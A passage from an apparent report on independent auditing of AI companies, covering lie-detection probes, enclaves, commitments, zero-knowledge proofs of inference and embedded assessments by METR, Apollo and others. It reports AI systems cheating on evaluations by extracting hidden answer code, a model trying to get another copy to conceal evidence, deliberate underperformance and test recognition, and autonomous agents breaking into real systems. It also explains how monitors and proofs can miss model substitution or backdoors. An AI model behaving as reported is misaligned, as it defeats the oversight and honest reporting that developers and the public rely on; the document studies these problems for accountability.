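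The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it fell to about chance for two of the models. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learnt features specific to the lies in their training data. A real auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of dishonesty to look for, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

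Goyal and colleagues tested no guardrails, and two of their tasks used tiny models. Their trade-off maps also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, selected by test score, which inflates all the results. Their reasoning should therefore apply to guardrails better than their numbers do. A refusal rate, like unequal treatment, is measured by averaging over outputs, so an auditor should ask for more queries before asking for activations. Testing whether a model refuses only because it recognises a test is closer to lie detection, where limited access to activations could be as useful as thousands of queries.

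The study also appears to contradict Charnock and colleagues, who doubted that model access, information and time could replace one another. But Goyal and colleagues varied access, queries and computing power, which is a different set of dimensions. An auditor may be able to use more queries in place of activations and still have no substitute for the training records.

### When deep access still leaves the answer unclear

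METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows a limit that better access wouldn't have removed. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces Sol as OpenAI's new flagship, though newer models have since replaced it. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without guardrails), and the model's raw reasoning text, along with a setup guide for outside assessors and updated answers to some of METR's questions about risk. METR had far more access than a customer gets, but it didn't have the weights.

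METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

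| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Access to the weights wouldn't have helped METR decide whether a task completed by cheating should count. Excluding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and time to write them, more than it needed deeper access to the model.

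METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on the company's own figures, which an independent test is supposed to check.

METR's evaluation concentrated on what the model could do. METR learnt about the model's misbehaviour from its own observations and from incidents that OpenAI disclosed. The misbehaviour included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because a company that catches this much would probably also catch something worse.

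By the same reasoning, if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, it might have improved, or training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says that an ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, which it understood to be a check for confidential material. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

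## Testing a model without exposing its secrets

METR's confidentiality agreement protected OpenAI's secrets by limiting what METR could publish. Other arrangements limit what an auditor can see or copy, and some also hide the auditor's questions from the company.

### What companies fear

A copy of the weights is the most valuable thing a company could lose, because whoever holds it can run the model without filters and train its refusals away. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic limits uploads from its servers so that copying the weights would take a long time. But they point out that a company can't easily cap the text it sends to customers, and that its servers may produce about a terabyte of text a day. The largest models take up several terabytes, so a thief who controlled the servers and could disguise weights as replies might in principle need only days to copy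 them. That threat comes from intruders and insiders, because an auditor who sends questions through an interface doesn't control the servers.

Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Carlini and others used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as its internal width. This works because the model computes its scores for 100,000 or so tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and enough scores reveal how long that list is. The width is worth far less to a competitor than the weights. Training methods are more likely to leak through people, since an auditor who works for several companies can't forget what they learnt at one when they work for the next.

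Testers are supposed to find the weaknesses of filters, and a finding can do damage even if no attacker uses it. A report of a bypass that Anthropic later judged minor led to the suspension of Fable 5. Testers could also misuse a helpful-only model, because it is trained to comply. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who wants help with a cyberattack.

Users' conversations are also at risk, because some audits need records of real traffic and promises about data sometimes fail. Kang (2026) writes in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that in November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several businesses that run AI models for others. Some of the affected requests were covered by "zero data retention" terms. The businesses running the models were at fault, so the case gives auditors as much reason for caution as it gives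 companies.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a model's score means little if the questions have leaked into its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely and think safeguards from other industries can probably contain the risk. That seems right for most documents and test results, but it is less convincing for weights, because a company can't take back a leaked copy.

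### Interfaces and supervised rooms

With structured access, the company keeps the model on its own servers and gives the auditor a special interface to it. The auditor might, for example, fine-tune a copy of the model through the interface without holding the weights. The company can give the auditor a temporary account, restrict it to the functions the audit needs, and log every action. But the company can usually see the auditor's questions, and the auditor has to trust that the interface connects to the right model.

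Documents such as training records and filter thresholds are better suited to a supervised room on company premises. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and personnel screening as routine in other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors will still remember what they read, even if the files never leave the building.

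For material too sensitive even for that, Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system read it and give the auditors a summary. The auditors would then need to know which model wrote the summary and what instructions it was given, because the company could use the prompt to influence the findings.

### How an enclave hides data from both sides

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

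The auditor also needs to know what the software inside will do with the questions, which encryption alone doesn't show. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The chip signs the list of hashes with its private key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of software the auditor has inspected. If they match, the auditor sends the questions in encrypted form. The company makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

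Either side may also want to hide part of its code. In the design by Trask and colleagues, hidden code can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The first pilot, in 2024, tested GPT-2, by then five years old, on just five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. In 2026 Google put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave on one Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, an auditing research institute, tested it on questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate private test.

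The 2026 pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so the partners couldn't inspect all of it or hold it to the approved list. Outsiders can't rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its hash. A Google service signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Google also owned the model and ran the computers, so AVERI had to place a lot of trust in the company it was hiding its questions from. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The setup should still prevent accidental leaks into training data, but the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for a test in which uninspected code handled the questions.

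Enclaves add little computing overhead, which Trask and colleagues put below 5%. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites H100 measurements of 2.9% when the chip handles 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handles one. Legal work and code review now take more effort than the hardware does.

Model size is a harder limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers, reports that current enclaves generally don't suit models of several terabytes. Enclaves also offer limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the chip. A large model runs on many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted report from one of them might not give auditors enough information.

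### Commitments

A company can use hashes to commit to a version of its system without revealing it. It publishes

C = H(r, m)

where m is the file, r is a long random number and H is the hash function. If the company later reveals m and r, anyone can recompute C and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

The random number r matters most when the secret is short. If the file contained only a filter threshold with two decimal places and was hashed without r, an outsider could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. Including r prevents this because the outsider would have to guess r as well.

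A commitment takes almost no computation and hides the model from everyone until the company opens the commitment. However, a company could commit to one model and serve another, so someone still has to verify that the answers users receive come from the committed model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can provide that link. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the committed weights produced a particular output from a particular input.

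In simplified form, the company turns the model's calculation into a polynomial P that is zero everywhere if every step is correct. If any step is wrong, P can be zero at no more than d points, where d is its degree. The company commits to P, and only then does a random choice fix the point x at which the checker tests it. If there are p possible points, a false calculation passes with probability at most

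d / p

With a degree of one million and 2^64 possible points, that is about one in 18 trillion. The company also mixes random numbers into the values it reveals, so no one can learn anything about the weights from them.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. One H100 produced proofs at about 110 tokens per second (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Each 1,024-token request needs a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026).

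Proving a reply still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it. That is far too much for every conversation, but an audit needs relatively few proofs. At 110 tokens per second, one chip could generate proofs for 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about two hours and 40 minutes. Checking them would take just under five hours.

FlashProve proves less than those figures suggest. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, explains that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. The proof covers a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, because floating-point results can vary slightly between runs. On two sets of text, that version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A company would have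 to serve the rewritten model for the proofs to describe its product exactly.

Solberg's own system proves every token of a reply. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model costs 6.4 cents. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits only open models.

Song keeps the company's normal arithmetic and checks only a random sample of the calculation, so at the default settings a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. A full proof for one reply took about 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

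*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation. It reveals only the values along a path through the network and generates a proof in a fraction of a millisecond. But the proof includes some of the model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret would want to limit how many proofs it gave out.

| Arrangement | What it hides | What someone must still trust | Main cost or limit |
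|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Weights, from the auditor | The company, to connect the right model and not to keep the questions | Staff time |
| Supervised room | Documents, from everyone but the auditors | The auditors' discretion | Staff time and travel |
| Enclave | Weights from the auditor, questions from the company | The chip maker and the code inside | About 3–15% more computing; unsuited to the largest models |
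| Commitment | The committed files, from everyone | The company, to use the committed version | Almost none |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, from anyone who checks | The mathematics and the software | About 70–95 times the GPU time |

To produce a zero-knowledge proof, the company has to run the model on the auditor's questions, so it sees them. An auditor who wants to keep the questions secret therefore needs to run the test in an enclave, and can use proofs later to check the public service.

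### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the developer of System B, the imaginary system whose filter makes up for weak tuning, agrees to an audit and publishes separate commitments to its weights, system prompt, filter and filter threshold. If the developer later changes only the threshold, only that commitment changes, so anyone can see which part is different.

The auditor writes 1,000 harmful requests and commits to them, along with the rules for grading the answers, so that neither can change once the results are known. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working version in which the enclave signs a report linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The researchers ran it with 500 prompts on each of three safety benchmarks.

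One side then rents and starts the enclave. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the only privilege this gives that side is the power to switch the enclave off. Both sides check the signed list of software, then review and approve each other's code. The company sends in its files, and the enclave confirms that they match the commitments. The auditor sends in the questions.

The enclave runs the 1,000 requests twice, first with the filter on and then with it off, and releases two counts. For System B, the counts are again six and 60. The auditor learns these counts without receiving the weights, prompt or threshold. Two counts between 0 and 1,000 contain at most 20 bits of information, less than it takes to store three letters of ordinary text.

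When so little is released, a program inside the enclave has to grade the answers, and it may misjudge them. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff evaluated the outputs themselves. A reasonable compromise would be to let the auditor read a random sample of answers, chosen inside the enclave, to estimate how often the program is wrong.

Weeks after the test, the auditor wants to know whether the public is using the version that passed. The simplest method is to compare the public service's answers with the tested model's answers. But such comparisons fail when the company sends 20% or fewer of requests to another model, according to research that Song cites.

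The company could instead run its public service in enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that does this and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. How far outsiders can trust the service then depends on who enforces the policy. In Anthropic's design for protected servers, a key server determines which environments are trusted. Anthropic says it is exploring ways for other parties to validate the code and run independent key servers.

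If the model is too large for that, the auditor can send ordinary requests from customer accounts, choose 30 of the replies at random and only then ask for proofs. The order matters because a company that knew which requests the auditor would check could send only those to the approved model. If the company used a different model for 10% of requests and the proofs caught every substitution, the chance that all 30 replies passed would be 0.9^30, or about 4%.

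A proof that checks only one token is weaker because it misses a substitution whenever both models would choose the same token. If they would agree nine times in ten, and the company substitutes a model in one request in ten, the proof exposes a substitution in only one request in 100. By the 3/n rule, the auditor would then need about 300 proofs for a 95% chance of catching the company.

For System B, the bigger problem is that proofs about the model don't cover the filter. Song's first version excludes separate classifiers, though a company could commit to them in the same way and prove their scores. Until someone builds that, the auditor could confirm that the company is running the tested weights without noticing that the filter is off.

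The result also goes out of date quickly. A new filter like the one Anthropic gave Fable 5 would make System B's count of six obsolete. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Published commitments would make this easy to enforce if the company had to update them.

### Questions that need other evidence

The auditor has established that this version answers few of these requests without seeing any training data or reward signals. However, the counts don't explain the model's behaviour. System B's model refused 940 requests without the filter, perhaps because it recognised harm, reacted to certain words, or recognised a test. An enclave could also run probes on the model's activations and release only the results, which would help to separate these explanations, but the company would have to agree to that analysis in advance.

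Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to judge whether they were any good, because other experts can't review them. The enclave would run the test correctly even if all 1,000 questions were in English and came from one writer. The auditor might ask a second organisation to inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish a sample and stop using those questions. An enclave that lets nothing out also can't be used to test how an agent behaves on the live internet.

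The audit also would not reveal a hidden aim. A model with a backdoor still has a valid hash, and a proof that it produced a certain answer is valid whether or not a trigger would change the model's behavior.

Some researchers want to extend the same methods to training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a developer could in principle use enclaves from pretraining onwards, though running a finished model in one is easier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs of training to models with up to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes about two minutes per billion. Participants at the May 2026 workshop still treated assurance about training as a subject for future research. Even if a company fully proved that it used the declared data and procedure, the auditor would still have to work out what the model had learnt.

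## Who has been let in, and on what terms

Enclaves and proofs can protect a company's secrets during an audit, but the company still decides whether to allow one. Five questions help to judge how independent an auditor is:

1. Who chooses the auditor?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the questions?
4. Whom may the auditor interview?
5. Who approves publication?

A company can influence the result through any of these without falsifying anything. System B has weak tuning and a strong filter. Its developer could choose a firm that never tests with the filter off, agree only to questions about the finished product, or keep the engineers who tuned the model away from the auditor. The auditor could then do careful, honest work and still report only that System B answers six in every 1,000 harmful requests.

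AI companies have given outsiders far more access since 2025, mostly to study whether models might work against their developers or how much AI is speeding up AI research. Much less of the new access concerns the guardrails on products that people use.

### Short tests before release

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI describes its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It invites the testers and offers all of them payment, which some decline. Payment does not depend on the results. Outside laboratories use their own methods but sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

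The contract extracts that OpenAI published treat anything an unreleased model writes as confidential. If a tester found a serious fault and OpenAI then shelved the model, the tester would need written permission to describe the fault.

Some of these tests bear directly on guardrails, because groups that tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons received versions with and without safeguards. Comparing those versions distinguishes System A from System B. But the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that tests with lowered safeguards don't measure how OpenAI's public products ordinarily behave.

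Other pre-release tests covered different problems. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for behaviour such as scheming, which means covertly working against the developer. It found evidence that a version of the Claude model deliberately underperformed and often recognised that it was being tested. These findings are important, but a customer can't use them to judge how often the product will answer a harmful request. The UK institute AISI has done more to measure that, when companies have allowed it.

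In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's models, published its findings and relaxed some of its own external safeguards for the other. OpenAI tested whether Claude models resisted jailbreaks and kept to the system prompt when a user contradicted it. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse much more readily than o3 or Claude models did. This was closer to a test of guardrails than most outside work, but it mainly tested the tuned models because the companies had relaxed some external safeguards.

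A rival is an unusual auditor because it has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to publicise them, but also knows that the company it is auditing is about to publish a report on the auditor's models.

### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning text, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

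None of them had the right to approve the public report, though METR notified them by sending a draft a week before publication. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval, so it was substantially more independent this time.

But METR also let any company withdraw unannounced until that company had approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. This also gave the four that stayed some leverage, because METR could have lost a quarter of its material by pressing one of them too hard.

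METR depends on companies' goodwill, and it says its relationships with them influenced its reporting decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, though an auditor without those relationships might have done the same.

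The report examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It was not designed to test the guardrails on public products.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days investigating seven agreed questions, without sending any queries to the main model involved. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) names METR as the organisation that investigated the breach.

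The inquiry took only 18 days of work, even if all three researchers worked full-time. An agreed list of questions makes such a short inquiry manageable but leaves little room to follow an unexpected lead. Records can show what a model did in one incident, but someone has to run the model repeatedly to estimate how often it would do the same again.

The breach persuaded many people that outsiders needed to see more than a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when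 it recognises that it is being tested.

Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work itself, but the first two points are hard to dispute. They apply less to guardrails on public products. Those filters protect the version that customers use, so the right version to test is the final one, with its filters. A longer stay inside the company would add to that test but not replace it.

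### Pledges of employee-level access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, said they would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. An embedded assessor is an external auditor who works inside a company and can use some of its internal resources.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing organisations, set out its conditions in an open letter on 18 September. According to The News International, it wanted outside assessors to have the same systems, data, tools and working spaces as the company's own assessors. It also wanted them to be able to reach the board and publish their results without retaliation. It asked each company to admit several groups with different specialities, so that companies would find it harder to rely on one friendly auditor. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton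 and Stuart Russell. The forum's members include METR and AVERI, the institute that tested Google's model in an enclave, so some of the groups setting the conditions also hoped to carry out the assessments.

OpenAI published its own position within days. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives it time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is sensible if the finding is a working way past a filter, because early publication would help attackers, but it is harder to justify if the finding is that the company skipped a safety test.

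Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies feared that assessors would carry secrets to a rival. One proposal was for company staff to watch the assessors as they worked. Another was to bar assessors embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. The second proposal addresses the risk directly and would do little harm to the audit. Constant observation could do more, because an employee is unlikely to criticise the company to an assessor while a colleague watches.

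Another of Reuters' sources pointed to a problem that neither measure solves. To judge a model's risk, an outsider may need information that the company considers a trade secret, such as a filter's exact threshold or the amount of computing power spent on safety.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic acted on its pledge first. On 15 October it announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes the access as employee-level.

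METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, on weaker terms. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version. Five days after the October announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published another review under an old agreement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication.

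The company did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording and method after comments from Anthropic, but kept all their conclusions.

For the next assessment, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 days of work, more than seven times the most the Hugging Face inquiry could have involved. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

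METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

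The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published without redactions, while the one with more independent terms lost much of its evidence, probably because the second team had seen more. A review of one report contains few secrets that aren't already in the report, but a team that spends 11 weeks with internal data will base its conclusions on information a competitor would want. Deeper access can therefore improve the auditor's judgment but leave readers with less of the evidence behind it.

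METR did keep two important rights. It could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its own findings depended on the missing material, and it could publish disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written during the same assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Amodei had promised freedom to publish "key findings", and Anthropic met that narrow standard.

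The company had more influence over the questions. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public learnt only that the check had been planned. That is useful, but an auditor with full control over the questions would have finished the check.

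METR refused payment, but some conflicts of interest remained. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

Outside scrutiny helped in one case before the auditor had finished reading, because preparing the records exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search for incidents. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff gathering transcripts to share with METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

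Very little of METR's work at Anthropic concerned guardrails on released products. The models in those four incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed in October, runs to more than 60 pages, and according to the contents page, only about one covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models in customers' hands. The November assessment was about the speed of research. Some findings are indirectly relevant, because a company whose models improve twice as fast has less time to retrain its filters between releases. But METR didn't report how many harmful answers those filters miss.

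### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI describes the work as independent evaluations of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Depending on the assessment, the groups may see source code, training data, monitoring records and versions of a model from different points in training. This is much more access than pre-release testers used to get.

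| Organisation | What it will examine | Bearing on guardrails in released products |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers in training, tests and internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Little |
| Goodfire | Models' internal signals, to monitor and debug training | Indirect, if OpenAI uses the findings to improve its tuning |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Indirect, through the training that shapes later products |
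| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Some, since it will publish results only on released models |

None of these assessments is designed to measure how often ChatGPT answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, or what its filters miss. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Those monitors check for misaligned models, whereas a product's filters mostly check for harmful requests and answers.

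The four groups also differ in how independent they are. Within the selected training run, METR will set its own priorities and decide which experiments to repeat. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying it still makes their relationship unusual for a company and its assessor.

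Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay them. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

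Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see the material withheld from the public. Transluce says this arrangement isn't comparable to "employee-level" access, and it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

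### Apollo's terms and the dispute over them

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports and list in each the questions it couldn't assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This rule protects Apollo against open censorship, but it will be hard to apply when a number would both embarrass OpenAI and help a competitor.

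The terms on interviews are more restrictive. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

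Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list believes that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. She writes to Apollo, which must bring in OpenAI before it can discuss the details with her. If OpenAI won't confirm her account, Apollo has to find the evidence in the records it can see, which may not cover that run. The confirmation requirement is reasonable because one person's memory may be wrong. It is harder to defend making Apollo notify OpenAI before the conversation, since that would discourage the employees an auditor most needs to hear from.

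Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four groups could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

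Both sides have a point. The agreements give outsiders more than earlier OpenAI tests did, and no law forced the company to sign them. But they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised, since an employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements and the choice of groups, also concluded that they fall short of that promise.

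Apollo, one of the assessors, made the strongest criticism. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published seven weeks before the announcement, sets out those standards and proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. One such claim is that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use, which assessors can't check using only records of one part of one model's training.

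Apollo was able to say this in public, which is evidence that the right to describe limits has some effect. The statement also helps readers interpret the final reports, because if Apollo finds nothing, they will know how limited its search was.

### The White House accord

The American government has also asked for outside auditors but has not required them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The companies and the government's AI task force have since agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

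By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By the same date, it should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

This would bring all six companies under the same expectation for the first time, including Nvidia and SpaceX, which took no part in METR's report on four companies. But the commitment to hire an auditor leaves nearly all of the five questions to the company. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, and the two agree on the audit's questions, the interviews and the right to publish. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

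OpenAI describes its November agreements as part of meeting the accord, which suggests that the companies have a lot of freedom in interpreting it. An auditor could compare a product with its filters on and off, or spend the whole contract reviewing internal policies. Unlike in an audit required by law, the scope would depend on what the company agreed to, and a company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract that covers no tests of its guardrails.

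## What laws require companies to open to auditors

The White House accord is voluntary, but the European Union and three American states have passed laws that bind AI developers. These laws impose four duties that are easy to confuse:

1. Publishing a safety framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and limits serious risks.
2. Reporting incidents to a government office.
3. Submitting to an audit, in which an outsider checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do.
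4. Giving a regulator or auditor access to the model itself.

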